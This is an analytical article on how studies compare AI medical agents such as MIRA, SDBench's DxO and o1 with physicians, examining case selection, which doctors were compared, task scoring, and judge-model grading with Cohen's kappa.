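Everyone also had to enter treatments, which the researchers compared with current guidelines. On average, MIRA followed 81% of the guideline items that applied to a patient, and the board-certified physicians followed 46%. Painkillers account for much of this difference. MIRA prescribed a suitable painkiller to 92% of the appendicitis patients in this comparison, and the physicians did so for 24%. The physicians certainly knew that appendicitis is painful, so they probably left routine orders for someone else to enter, or didn't bother with them in a simulation. Their omission of routine orders also distorted the study's score for patients'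 regular medicines.

For pulmonary embolism, where leaving out treatment could be fatal, the gap was much smaller. MIRA prescribed an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing, to 97% of these patients, and the physicians to 87%. The gap in antibiotic choice for urinary tract infection is harder to dismiss, because MIRA's choices met the guidelines in 78% of patients and the physicians' in only 22%. Local prescribing habits might account for some of this difference.

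### What the referees objected to

*Nature* published the referees' reports on every version of the paper, along with the replies from Kather and his co-authors. One referee wrote that the first version's central claims were "not yet supported by the evidence presented". That version compared the agent with only the mixed group of six, and all three referees who wrote reports criticised the group as too small, too junior or both.

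Kather replied that the group was typical of German emergency departments, where residents provide most of the care and no board certification in emergency medicine exists. The researchers nevertheless recruited the four board-certified physicians and repeated the comparison. This was the most important change in the review, because it cut the measured gap from about 16 points to about 10 without any change to the agent. Kather told the referees that the revised text would emphasise that the agent "performs comparably" to physicians. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* still reports in its abstract that in simulations the agent "outperformed physicians in diagnostic accuracy". This is true of the ten physicians who took part.

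#### Tests that nobody had ordered

A referee also criticised the "N/A" replies as unrealistic. Kather defended them and rejected SDBench's practice of inventing the missing results. Some MIRA patients take more than 26 drugs, and Kather argued that even small errors about their effects would carry through the rest of the case. An "N/A" also resembles an ordinary hospital problem, such as a spoiled blood sample or a broken laboratory machine.

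These are good reasons not to invent results, but an "N/A" still reveals information, which is why Nori and colleagues abandoned such replies. In the pneumonia example, the "N/A" for D-dimer, a test for blood clots, hints that the Boston doctors were not very worried about a clot. The selection of cases probably strengthens such hints, because the researchers accepted a patient only if the record contained the tests needed for that patient's diagnosis, such as lipase for pancreatitis or a chest image for pneumonia. A request for the decisive test therefore returns a result, while a request for a test that points to another disease may well return "N/A". The physicians could use the same hints, and the study doesn't measure how much they helped either side.

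#### Patients who could have gone home

The 574 patients include only people who were admitted to hospital, because MIMIC-IV lacks histories and examination findings for those whom emergency doctors sent home. When two referees asked how the agent would handle patients who didn't need to be admitted, the researchers wrote 80 new cases, 40 of pneumonia and 40 of pulmonary embolism, as variations on 20 MIMIC-IV patients.

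MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed to stay, the result The Decoder reports. It also admitted nine of the 42 who could safely have gone home. Emergency doctors would usually rather admit a patient unnecessarily than send home one who needs to stay, but hospital beds are limited. Even with no misses in 38 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as about 8%, and possibly higher because many of the cases are near-copies of one another. Kather's tables give only MIRA's results on this test, so it isn't clear whether physicians would have done better. Every patient had one of the two diseases, so the test doesn't show how MIRA would handle someone with a harmless cough.

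#### Clear diagnoses only

Another referee argued that the researchers had removed patients with ambiguous diagnoses, who are common in real emergency departments. Kather replied that they had removed only cases with missing data. For example, some pneumonia patients had arrived with a chest X-ray from another hospital that never entered the Boston record. Physicians reviewed 600 candidate cases and dropped 26 for such reasons.

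An earlier selection rule probably did more than those 26 exclusions to make the cases clear. The researchers used both the emergency department diagnosis and the discharge diagnosis to exclude patients whom doctors had first admitted with a completely different diagnosis. The physicians who reviewed the candidates also knew the recorded diagnosis when they judged whether the first day's information could support it. The selection therefore left out most patients whose first doctors had misdiagnosed them, though it could still include patients with vague complaints.

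The researchers selected cases partly on whether the Boston emergency doctors who originally treated the patients had reached roughly the right diagnosis, so those doctors' accuracy on this set is close to 100%. The four board-certified physicians in the simulation scored 78.1%. Because of how the cases were selected, this gap doesn't show that the Boston doctors are better. But it does suggest that the simulation's physicians lacked something useful, perhaps the sight of the patient or a standard panel of blood tests.

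A later check supports this explanation. At a referee's request, a board-certified physician read the first-day information for 90 of the cases and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all of them. Kather's reply leaves unclear whether this physician already knew the recorded diagnoses. If not, physicians in the main test lost points mostly by failing to gather information, not by misreading it.

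#### A patient who tells the story too well

One referee worried most about the simulated patient. Its answers come from a history a doctor had already organized, so it may describe symptoms more clearly than a sick person would. The researchers rephrased 622 questions from real sessions, and a physician found the patient's answers consistent 99.4% of the time. The researchers also read all 933 conversations in the main comparison and found none in which the patient revealed the diagnosis. Another 880 prompts written to trick it into revealing the diagnosis did not succeed.

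The referee was satisfied but noted that only a study with real patients could fully remove the concern.

In six further experiments, the researchers made the patient difficult, for instance by having it insist that it was healthy or speak only French. According to the supplement, MIRA got 94% of 80 cases right with the ordinary patient and between 84% and 92% with the difficult ones. Over all 480 comparisons, it got 41 cases wrong that it had got right with the ordinary patient and 12 right that it had got wrong, an average drop of six percentage points. However, Kather told the referees that MIRA's performance did not get worse, and The Decoder repeated this.

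None of the six drops was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. The 94% accuracy with the ordinary patient may also have been high by chance, as it is about five points above MIRA's accuracy on the full set. A modest loss remains quite possible, though, and a loss of six points would erase more than half of MIRA's lead if physicians coped better with such patients. The experiments didn't include physicians, who might have lost just as much accuracy.

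#### Requests the researchers declined

The researchers turned down several other requests. One referee suggested surveying the physicians on how realistic the simulation felt, which would have helped explain the skipped examinations, but Kather answered that their memories would no longer be reliable. He also declined to add several thousand cases, and said that having a clinician play the record system and introduce realistic delays would be a separate study. The patients still all come from one hospital. The paper now acknowledges that GPT-4o may have seen MIMIC-IV data in training, so MIRA's accuracy could be an upper limit.

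### PhysicianBench

Liu and colleagues at Stanford based PhysicianBench's 100 tasks on electronic consultations, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a written question. The specialist reads the patient's record and replies with advice on tests, treatment or referral. The questions cover 21 specialties. For each task, the researchers loaded a de-identified Stanford patient record into a separate simulated system, which also uses FHIR.

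The agent can't interview the patient. It has 14 tools for searching the record, placing orders and writing documents, and needs an average of 27 tool calls per task. Earlier benchmarks of this type required much less work. Liu and colleagues cite MedAgentBench, whose 300 clinician-written tasks are mostly single steps, such as retrieving one laboratory value or placing one order.

The researchers divided the 100 tasks into 670 checkpoints. Some test whether the agent found the necessary data, and others test its reasoning, orders or written notes. In a task about atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, the agent may have to find the patient's age and past diagnoses, calculate a standard stroke-risk score from them, and decide whether the patient needs an anticoagulant. A program can recalculate the score and compare it with the agent's. Programs also check whether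 the record contains the right order at the right dose. Judge models grade the reasoning and the notes.

An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, Claude Opus 4.7 29%, and the best open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, 19%. With only 100 tasks, the three-point difference between the two Claude models could easily be due to chance. The agents made errors in searching, reasoning and ordering, and no single weakness caused most of the failures.

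GPT-5.5 succeeded on all three attempts at 28% of the tasks. If it had an equal 46% chance of success on every task, that figure would be about 10%, so it can evidently do some tasks reliably and others only occasionally or never.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 is much newer than the models inside MIRA, but its PhysicianBench score is barely half of MIRA's score, so differences in the tasks and scoring must account for most of the gap between the two.

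MIRA's 88.9% measures a single result per case, whether the final diagnosis was right. An agent on PhysicianBench has to get through the whole task, and small error rates add up quickly over several steps. Suppose an agent passes each checkpoint 89% of the time, and its errors are independent of one another. Its chance of passing all 6.7 checkpoints in an average task is:

0.89^6.7 ≈ 46%

If errors were independent, an agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time would score 46%, as GPT-5.5 did. In practice, an agent that misses a key laboratory result will probably also reason badly about it, so GPT-5.5's true pass rate per checkpoint could be somewhat below 89%. Its score is still compatible with getting most individual steps right.

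MIRA would also score lower under all-or-nothing scoring. It diagnosed nearly every case of appendicitis, but its antibiotics met the guideline for only 55% of the appendicitis patients the researchers checked. A benchmark that required both the diagnosis and the right antibiotic would give it at most 55% on those patients.

The case of the man with the fevers shows the same effect. In MIRA's test, an agent would succeed by ending the case with the diagnosis "brucellosis". A PhysicianBench version might require the agent to find the culture result, recognise the disease, prescribe two antibiotics together at the right doses, arrange a follow-up appointment and write a note for his family doctor. An agent that did everything except prescribe the second antibiotic would fail the task, and the omission would matter to the patient because one antibiotic alone often fails to cure brucellosis.

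PhysicianBench's questions are probably harder than MIRA's too. They come from cases where a primary care doctor had decided to ask a specialist for help, while MIRA's patients each had one of eight well-known diseases that their first doctors had mostly recognised.

Without physician scores, the tasks' difficulty for people is hard to judge. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks but did not complete them. Specialists answered the original questions, so human experts can evidently handle the medical part. But those specialists were writing for a colleague, not for a grader with a list of checkpoints. A sensible two-line reply could fail on documentation, much as physicians in the MIRA study lost credit for painkillers they didn't enter.

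In PhysAssistBench, the benchmark in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, an agent can fail a task by missing something in either the patient conversation or the hospital record, so a low score alone doesn't show whether the agent needs to improve its interviewing or its record-keeping.

The leading scores on these benchmarks are also likely to go out of date quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the best agents would probably now score above 46%. MIRA's models are older still. The Decoder notes that MIRA's developers, unlike AMIE's, did not test how much of its performance came from the surrounding software rather than the underlying model. A newer model would still need tools that connect it to the record system, but it might do just as well without the planning tool. MIRA's code is public, so researchers with access to MIMIC-IV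 could test this by running a current model on the same 311 cases with and without that tool.

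## Which doctors are compared, and under what conditions

Physicians' scores depend on who the physicians are and the conditions they work under. In the MIRA study, recruiting board-certified physicians cut the agent's lead from about 16 points to about 10. Researchers also decide whether the doctors work alone, what they can look up, how long they have and how much of the patient they can see. The usual choices tend to lower the physicians' scores, which widens the measured gap.

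### Experience

The best evidence on physician experience comes from a study of skin lesions by Anriot and colleagues in *JAMA Dermatology*. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) summarises the study, which tested PanDerm, a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks) that classifies images. PanDerm isn't a language-model agent, but the study included 652 physicians, far more than most agent studies.

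Each of the 1,117 cases came with the patient's details, the lesion's history, an ordinary photograph and a magnified image from a dermatoscope. The researchers deliberately included uncommon lesions and photographs of uneven quality. Each lesion belonged to one of nine diagnostic categories.

| Test-taker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Physicians with under 1 year of dermoscopy | 59.1% |
| All physicians | 65.9% |
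| PanDerm, magnified image only | 72.2% |
| Dermatologists with over 10 years of dermoscopy | 74.2% |

PanDerm led the beginners by 13 points and the average physician by six, but trailed the most experienced dermatologists by two, a small but statistically significant deficit. The size and direction of the gap therefore depended on which doctors PanDerm was compared with. A second version of PanDerm, which also used the ordinary photographs and patient details, scored only 66.3%, about the same as the average physician.

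The ranking also depended on the task. When the task was only to separate benign lesions from malignant ones, PanDerm produced far fewer false alarms than the physicians did, but the expert dermatologists detected the largest share of the cancers.

### Brodeur and colleagues' six experiments

Physicians' specialty matters as well as their experience, and it became the main point of dispute over a widely reported study in *Science*, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026). The study compared OpenAI's o1 series, reasoning models from late 2024, with several groups of physicians. Five of its six experiments used written cases.

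| Task | o1-preview | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnose 143 CPC cases | Listed the diagnosis in 78% | Less accurate on a subset of 101 |
| Write up the reasoning in 20 teaching cases | Perfect score on 78 of 80 write-ups | Attendings 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Choose next steps in 5 management cases | 89% of points | 34% |
| Reason through 6 unpublished diagnostic cases | 97% of points | 74% |
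| Estimate the probability of disease in 5 cases | Similar to GPT-4 | Estimates varied much more |

In the second row, attendings (fully trained hospital physicians) did better than residents, another sign that the gap narrows when the physicians are more senior. The 23-point difference in the fourth row could still be due to chance, because there were only six cases.

The physicians' scores in these experiments came from earlier studies. In a letter to *Science*, *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, Li objects that different graders marked the physicians and the model, possibly to different standards. Li also argues that the management rubric rewards long answers. One question offers 19 points across 22 items for investigating weight loss and deducts nothing for unnecessary tests, so a doctor who orders only the few best tests can't score well. This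 could explain a good part of the 55-point gap on those cases. o1-preview did not list a significantly larger share of the dangerous diagnoses than the physicians did, and that measure depends less on length.

#### The emergency patients

The sixth experiment tested the model and physicians on the same 76 real patients from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers selected patients at random from a two-week period, including only those admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. The 2024 preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* describes the method in more detail.

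They then took text from each patient's chart at three stages. The text from the first stage, triage, had the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, and the nurse's note. The second stage added the emergency physician's history, examination and reasoning, along with test results. The third added the admitting team's notes, including its assessment and plan.

Two internal medicine attendings and two models, o1 and the older GPT-4o, each read the text and listed up to five diagnoses at every stage. Two other internists had already chosen the reference diagnosis after reading the full record, including follow-up visits. They graded each list, which counted as correct if it contained that diagnosis or something very close to it.

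| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, o1 correctly diagnosed 51 patients, while the two physicians correctly diagnosed 42 and 38. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two patients. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at the third.

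Brodeur and colleagues describe the gap as widest at triage, but this is true only for the first physician. The second trailed the model by 17 points at triage and 20 at the next stage. The gap narrowed for both at admission, perhaps because the text by then contained the admitting doctors' own opinion, and copying the leading diagnosis from their note would probably have scored quite well.

The researchers tried to hide who had written each list. A separate language model spelled out abbreviations, and every list had the same format. The researchers also asked the graders to guess whether each list came from a person or a model. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. If both figures are shares of all the lists, that grader guessed on about one list in six and was right about 90% of the time. The other grader hardly ever guessed. The blinding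 therefore worked for most lists, though one grader could apparently recognise some of them.

#### What critics said

In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects that the study tested no emergency physicians. She argues that they have much more practice than internists at forming a differential from very little information. The internists trailed o1 at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle and roughly matched it at admission, which is internists' usual work. This pattern fits the objection, but also the simpler explanation that everyone had a strong hint from the admission notes.

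NPR's original headline, which The Public's Radio still carries as *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*, got the comparison wrong. NPR later issued a correction, and Michigan Public's version of the story, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026), omits "ER" from the headline.

Panthagani also argues that guessing the final diagnosis isn't the purpose of triage. An emergency doctor limited to listing five causes of chest pain will include rare but deadly ones, such as a tear in the aorta, and may leave out heartburn. That is good practice, but the doctor would lose credit whenever the patient turned out to have heartburn. It is therefore unclear whether recruiting emergency physicians would have raised the physicians' score through greater skill or lowered it through greater caution.

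Finally, she objects that o1 worked from information the emergency team had gathered. The two internists did too, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but it limits the result to reading charts.

Five outside experts commented in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation methods exemplary. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey thought the press release too optimistic, because the task was to give a second opinion, not to make real-time decisions. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted an analysis of which patients the model got wrong, since its errors might be concentrated among older people or those who don't speak English.

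The paper calls the emergency experiment a proof of concept and acknowledges that emergency decisions are often more about urgency, admission and immediate treatment than the exact diagnosis. The published version dropped "superhuman" from the preprint's title. Its list of limitations doesn't mention that the comparison used only two internists.

In interviews, the researchers defended the result but not the idea of replacing doctors. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told NPR that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. He thought it was unlikely to do as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital. In SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests*, Rodman says he feels "a little bit queasy" about how people might use some of the findings.

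### Reference works, time and pay

In the 2026 SDBench study, physicians with access to references got about 36% of the journal cases right, and those without got about 22%. References don't always help so much. On the management cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study, physicians who could use the internet and medical reference works scored 34%. A second group, who could also use GPT-4, scored 41%, almost exactly GPT-4's score alone. Xing suspects that these doctors deferred to the model instead of thinking independently. On the six diagnostic cases, GPT-4 scored 92% alone, but physicians who could consult it scored only 76%, two points above those who couldn't, so that group evidently didn't defer very much. Better tools should therefore narrow the gap, but only if physicians use them well.

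Time pressure probably widens the gap, because a language model can read a long case in seconds. According to Stanford HAI's *Can AI improve medical diagnostic accuracy*, the physicians tested on the six complex diagnostic vignettes had one hour to complete up to six of them. The 25 physicians without GPT-4 completed 119 cases, each taking about 13 minutes per case. SDBench's physicians took about 12 minutes per case. Doctors can normally read about a puzzling patient overnight and return to the problem. Neither study gave some physicians more time than others, so the size of the effect on their scores is unknown.

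How physicians are paid may have a similar effect, because a flat fee per case gives them a reason to hurry, while a bonus for each correct diagnosis gives them a reason to check their work. None of the main agent studies compared ways of paying physicians, so the size of this effect is also unknown.

### An unfamiliar interface

In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026) show how unfamiliar software can affect an experienced doctor. Their agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, played BodyInteract, a commercial training simulation with a 3D patient whose condition changes over time. The player has 20 minutes to stabilise the patient and then picks a diagnosis from four options.

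The researchers ran the agent 60 times on each of four cases. BodyInteract's developer supplied records of 14,691 student runs on the same cases, and one emergency physician played each case once. In the three emergency cases, the agent stabilised the patient in 95.0% of runs and the students in 89.3%. Diagnostic accuracy was nearly equal, at 82.8% for the agent and 83.6% for the students. The agent took 22% of the recommended opportunities to talk to the patient, and the students took 62%.

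The emergency physician stabilised and correctly diagnosed the patients with pneumonia and stroke but ran out of time on the patient with heart failure. The physician had decades of experience and probably ran out of time because of the software's menus, not a lack of medical knowledge. Searching them took most of the 20 minutes, whereas in a hospital the doctor would have told a nurse what to do. The agent didn't have to search, because the researchers had built software that pressed whichever button it named. On the two cases the physician finished, the agent's tests cost an average of $660 and the physician's $346.

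One doctor playing each case once can't represent emergency physicians in general, and the students are only a rough substitute. The records don't show why anyone was playing, so some may have been practising for fun.

#### Who gets which cases

The student comparison also shows how an uneven division of cases distorts a gap. The stroke case was the easiest of the three emergency cases, and it made up 79% of the student runs but only a third of the agent's. Students stabilised the patient in 94% of stroke runs, 78% of pneumonia runs and 52% of heart failure runs. With equal weight on each case, their average would be:

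(94 + 78 + 52) ÷ 3 ≈ 75%

The agent's lead then grows from about six points to about 20, which agrees with the researchers' own adjusted estimate.

Doctors are expensive and rarely attempt every case, so in many comparisons their scores may depend partly on which cases they were given. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a study of simulated primary care consultations in Polish, eight physicians each completed part of a set of 150 cases, while every AI system attempted all 150. The researchers standardised the results by case to account for this difference.

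### Seeing and examining the patient

Text-only tests leave out physical examination, a skill that doctors use constantly. The doctor treating the man with the fevers felt his enlarged spleen. In a text-based benchmark, someone else has already examined him, and a language model can read the written finding as easily as she can.

Two Google studies moved the consultation to video, which restored part of the physical examination. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026) compared a system called AI co-clinician with three primary care physicians on 20 scenarios. Medical residents played the patients, and the doctor or agent had to guide them through manoeuvres such as a test of shoulder strength. The agent matched the physicians at judging urgency, but the physicians scored higher overall on the criteria written for each case. The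 agent was weaker at physical examination and at reasoning about particular diseases.

A few months later, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a video version of AMIE against ten US primary care physicians on 100 scenarios, with a better result for the AI than in the earlier study. Clinicians who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE as good as or better than the physicians in every main area, including examination. The patient actors preferred the physicians for rapport, even though the physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show.

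The two studies used different systems, scenarios and physicians, so the difference in their results doesn't prove that the AI improved that much in three months. Three physicians are also too few to represent primary care physicians in general. But the second result suggests that video alone isn't enough to put physicians ahead of the AI.

In Nagda and colleagues' main study, AMIE consulted by both text and video while the physicians consulted only by video, so the study can't show how many points physicians lose when they have to type. A pilot tested physicians by text, audio and video, but it had only 20 consultations in each format, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

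Video also leaves out everything a doctor learns by touch, and actors can't simulate signs such as an enlarged spleen. Nagda and colleagues excluded skin complaints and restricted the scenarios to signs that actors could perform. Some evidence from real patients suggests that these limits matter. UCSF CODEX's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* describes an urgent care study in which reviewers preferred the AI's recommendations more often overall, but physicians did better when a patient needed a physical examination or had changing symptoms.

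### Generalists, specialists and teams

The main argument for treating generalists as the fair comparison is that people with new symptoms usually see a generalist first, and in many places they would wait months for a specialist or never see one. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports that Brodeur and colleagues expect AI to be particularly useful where access to specialists is limited. A clinic in such a place needs to know whether an agent would do better than the doctor on duty. If it would, the existence of even better specialists in a distant city is no reason to withhold it.

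The opposing argument is that a generalist's job is to notice that something is wrong and refer the patient to the right specialist, not to solve rare cases alone, and that this doesn't count toward the score on a benchmark like SDBench. Panthagani remarks that a language model might well beat a dermatologist at a neurosurgery exam, but that this wouldn't be very useful to know. A claim that AI outperforms expert doctors needs a comparison like the one in the dermatology study, where the doctors worked in their own field and the most experienced ones outperformed the AI.

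Teams would raise the physicians' score too, and the emergency experiment gives a rough idea of how much. At triage, the two internists had the right diagnosis on their lists for 55.3% and 50.0% of patients. If they had pooled their lists and their misses were unrelated, at least one of them would have had it for:

1 − (0.447 × 0.500) ≈ 78%

This estimate for two doctors is higher than o1's 67.1%. The real figure would be lower because both doctors will tend to miss the same obscure diseases, though it couldn't fall below 55.3%. The pair would also have to agree on which five of up to ten diagnoses to keep. Even so, a second opinion from a colleague could plausibly remove much of the gap.

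Comparing agents with generalists makes sense for a generalist's ordinary patients, but it is much less convincing for SDBench's CPC cases, which most generalists would have referred to a specialist. A better test, which none of the studies below ran, would let generalists refer difficult patients to the right specialists and then score the final diagnosis, the cost and the delay.

| Study | Physicians | Conditions | Agent v physicians |
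|---|---|---|---|
| Nori and colleagues, 2025 | 21 generalists | CPC cases, closed-book | 85.5% v 19.9% |
| Nori and colleagues, 2026 | Individual physicians | CPC cases, open-book | 83.2% v about 36% |
| Nori and colleagues, 2026 | Individual physicians | Emergency cases from hospital records | About 80% v about 47% |
| Ferber and colleagues | 4 board-certified physicians | Simulated record system, no test panels | 87.8% v 78.1% |
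| Tu and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Text chat with actors | Agent 12 points ahead |
| Shah and colleagues | 3 primary care physicians | Video, residents as patients | Physicians ahead overall |
| Nagda and colleagues | 10 primary care physicians | Video with actors | Agent level or ahead |
| Brodeur and colleagues, triage | 2 internists | Chart text, five diagnoses | 67.1% v 55.3% and 50.0% |
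| Brodeur and colleagues, admission | 2 internists | Chart text, five diagnoses | 81.6% v 78.9% and 69.7% |
| LaGrego, on skin lesions | Dermatologists with over 10 years of dermoscopy | Images and patient details | 72.2% v 74.2% |
| Meincke and colleagues | Students, not physicians | Timed simulation, four answer options | 82.8% v 83.6% |

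## Grading a diagnosis written in free text

For every accuracy figure in the physician comparisons, a grader had to decide whether a written diagnosis meant the same as the reference diagnosis. A program that accepted only identical text would reject many correct answers, because doctors seldom describe a disease in exactly the same words.

### Why exact matching fails

Some correct answers are graded as wrong because a disease has two names, such as "Hodgkin lymphoma" and "Hodgkin's disease." Hospital codes don't solve this, because several codes can be correct for one disease, as Kather points out. Records also contain misspellings, such as "laparscopic appendectomy" in MIMIC-IV.

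Other answers are more or less specific than the reference. Nori and colleagues describe one doctor who writes "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, and another who writes "infective endocarditis due to Staphylococcus aureus". They argue that both might treat the patient identically, which is debatable because the best antibiotic depends on the organism. The grader has to settle such questions case by case.

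An answer can also name a cause without its complication, or the complication without its cause. If the man with the fevers has brucellosis that has spread to his spine, neither "brucellosis" nor "infection of the spine" matches the full diagnosis.

A less strict program could search the answer for the name of the reference disease. If that disease were brucellosis, the program would accept "brucellosis is unlikely". It would also accept "brucellosis or lymphoma", which pairs the right disease with a wrong one.

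### SDBench's five-point scale

Physicians wrote the rubric that SDBench uses to grade the meaning of an answer. The rubric covers the disease, its cause, its site in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is.

| Score | What the answer looks like |
|---|---|
| 5 | Clinically identical to the reference, or more specific, with nothing unrelated or wrong added |
| 4 | Right disease, but a secondary detail is missing or slightly wrong |
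| 3 | Right general category with a major error, or a right diagnosis beside an unrelated one |
| 2 | Only superficial features in common, such as a different disease of the same type |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap with the reference |

Nori and colleagues set the pass mark at 4 because an answer with that score would leave the patient's management largely unchanged, whereas one that scores 3 would change the tests or the expected outcome.

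Suppose the reference diagnosis for the man with the fevers is "*Brucella melitensis* infection", and three doctors submit different answers. The first writes "brucellosis", which scores 4 and passes even though it omits the species. The second writes "brucellosis and lymphoma", which scores 3 because the unrelated cancer diagnosis would lead to a biopsy the man doesn't need. The third writes "spinal tuberculosis", a different bacterial infection, which scores 2.

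The second and third doctors both get no credit, although the second would probably have started the right antibiotics. Diagnostic accuracy discards that difference.

The cut-off is harder to apply if the reference diagnosis is "brucellosis with infection of the spine". The answer "brucellosis" leaves out a component, which suggests a score of 4. But doctors usually treat spinal brucellosis for longer, so a strict grader could reasonably give the answer a 3 and fail it.

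### Judge models

Fifteen ordinary language models attempted SDBench's 304 cases, producing 4,560 answers, not counting those from DxO or the physicians. Having doctors grade them all would be slow and expensive, so Nori and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 as a judge. It received the rubric, the full case file, the reference diagnosis and the submitted answer, and returned a score.

To check a judge model, researchers have doctors grade a sample of the same answers. For each of the 56 held-back cases, Microsoft's in-house physicians graded one answer from the most accurate version of DxO and one from the physicians in the study. They then compared their own pass or fail decisions with the judge's.

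#### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers on which two graders make the same decision. This share can be high even when the graders are careless, because two graders who pass almost every answer without reading it will agree most of the time.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the graders would agree if each kept the same pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

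The same observed agreement can therefore give quite different kappas. In both columns below, the graders agree on 93% of answers.

| | Each grader passes 85% of answers | Each grader passes 50% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance agreement | 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 |
| Kappa | (0.93 − 0.745) ÷ 0.255 ≈ 0.73 | (0.93 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 0.86 |

On SDBench, kappa between the judge and the doctors was 0.70 for DxO's answers and 0.87 for the physicians' answers. The judge and the doctors disagreed on only five of the 112 answers in total. If three of the five were DxO's and two were the physicians', pass rates of about 90% for DxO and 17% for the physicians would produce both kappas. DxO's lower kappa could then result from one extra disagreement and its high pass rate, rather than from the judge being less reliable on its answers.

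In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought the judge had been too strict. If all four of those answers came from physicians, correcting them would raise the physicians' accuracy in this sample by about seven points. Even if the fifth were counted against DxO, the corrections would close only a small part of a gap of more than 60 points. An outside panel would be more convincing than Microsoft's own doctors, but grading errors are very unlikely to explain SDBench's main result.

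### Judges from the same model family

SDBench used o3 to grade an agent that also ran on o3, so the judge might have passed a doubtful answer because the phrasing resembled its own. Doctors also assessed 112 of the answers, and the judge passed at most one that they thought should fail, which is evidence against this bias.

MIRA's lead over physicians was much smaller, so a biased judge would matter more there. GPT-4o powered both the agent and the models that graded it. In the *Peer Review File*, one referee warned of "style-matching bias" and noted that the researchers had checked only the judge that graded diagnoses. The referee suggested having doctors re-score some cases or using another company's model as the judge.

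A board-certified physician, who didn't know whether an answer came from MIRA or a person, checked each step that relied on a model. According to Kather, the physician agreed with the model judge on 96.5% of 200 diagnoses and 94.5% of 256 decisions about treatment guidelines.

Agreement of 96.5% on 200 diagnoses leaves seven in dispute. If half of the 200 came from MIRA and the judge had favoured it in every dispute, that bias would account for seven of the 9.7 points in the measured gap. Kather found no such bias, but the direct test used only 37 patients, each with one diagnosis from MIRA and one from a person, and produced few disagreements to analyse. Most of the disputed answers differed from the reference in their level of detail. These are unlikely to have all favoured MIRA, so the judge probably added little to its lead.

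One disputed answer was "possible lung infection or tumor progression", where the reference diagnosis was pneumonia. Kather suggests this could be an acceptable working diagnosis in an emergency department, because it would be enough to start care. Under SDBench's rubric it would probably score 3 and fail.

### Lenient matching and credit for length

A judge can also be too generous to everyone, as Sarvari and Al-fagih suspected of the more lenient one they tried.

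Grading in MIRA's study required deciding which differently named operations were equivalent. For example, a patient's record might list the removal of part of the duodenum and the removal of part of the pancreas as two procedures, while MIRA requested one operation that includes both. The judge accepted such answers as equivalent, and a surgeon who reviewed its decisions agreed with all of them.

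One of Kather's examples is less convincing. A record lists "midline insertion", the agent requests a central venous catheter, and Kather describes one as a subset of the other. A midline is a long catheter placed in an arm vein that stops short of the large central veins, so many doctors would call these different procedures. Hospital staff may use the terms loosely, but a generous rule could give the agent credit for requesting a more invasive procedure than the patient had.

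Recall, the share of recorded items that a test-taker also named, is also a problem because it doesn't penalise extra items, so a test-taker who requested every operation in the catalogue would have perfect recall. MIRA's recall for procedures was 53.5%, compared with 38.3% for the board-certified physicians. A referee objected that the metric did not account for unnecessary requests.

The researchers responded by adding precision, the share of requested items that were in the record. MIRA's precision was better than the physicians' for inflamed gallbladders and broadly similar for the other diseases. They also calculated a distance from the record, where lower is better, that penalises an extra procedure twice as heavily as a missing one. MIRA scored 0.415 and the board-certified physicians scored 0.556. MIRA's lead on procedures therefore didn't come from requesting everything.

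Like recall, rubrics that only add points reward longer answers. Li raised this objection to the management cases in Brodeur and colleagues' study. SDBench avoids most of the problem by asking for a single final diagnosis and failing any answer that adds an unrelated disease.

### "Continue home meds"

The most misleading metric in the MIRA study covered the medicines patients already took at home, which emergency doctors have to identify and decide whether to continue. The first version of the paper measured the share of each patient's recorded medicines that the test-taker entered as separate orders. MIRA scored 94.6%, and the mixed group of six physicians scored 5.1%.

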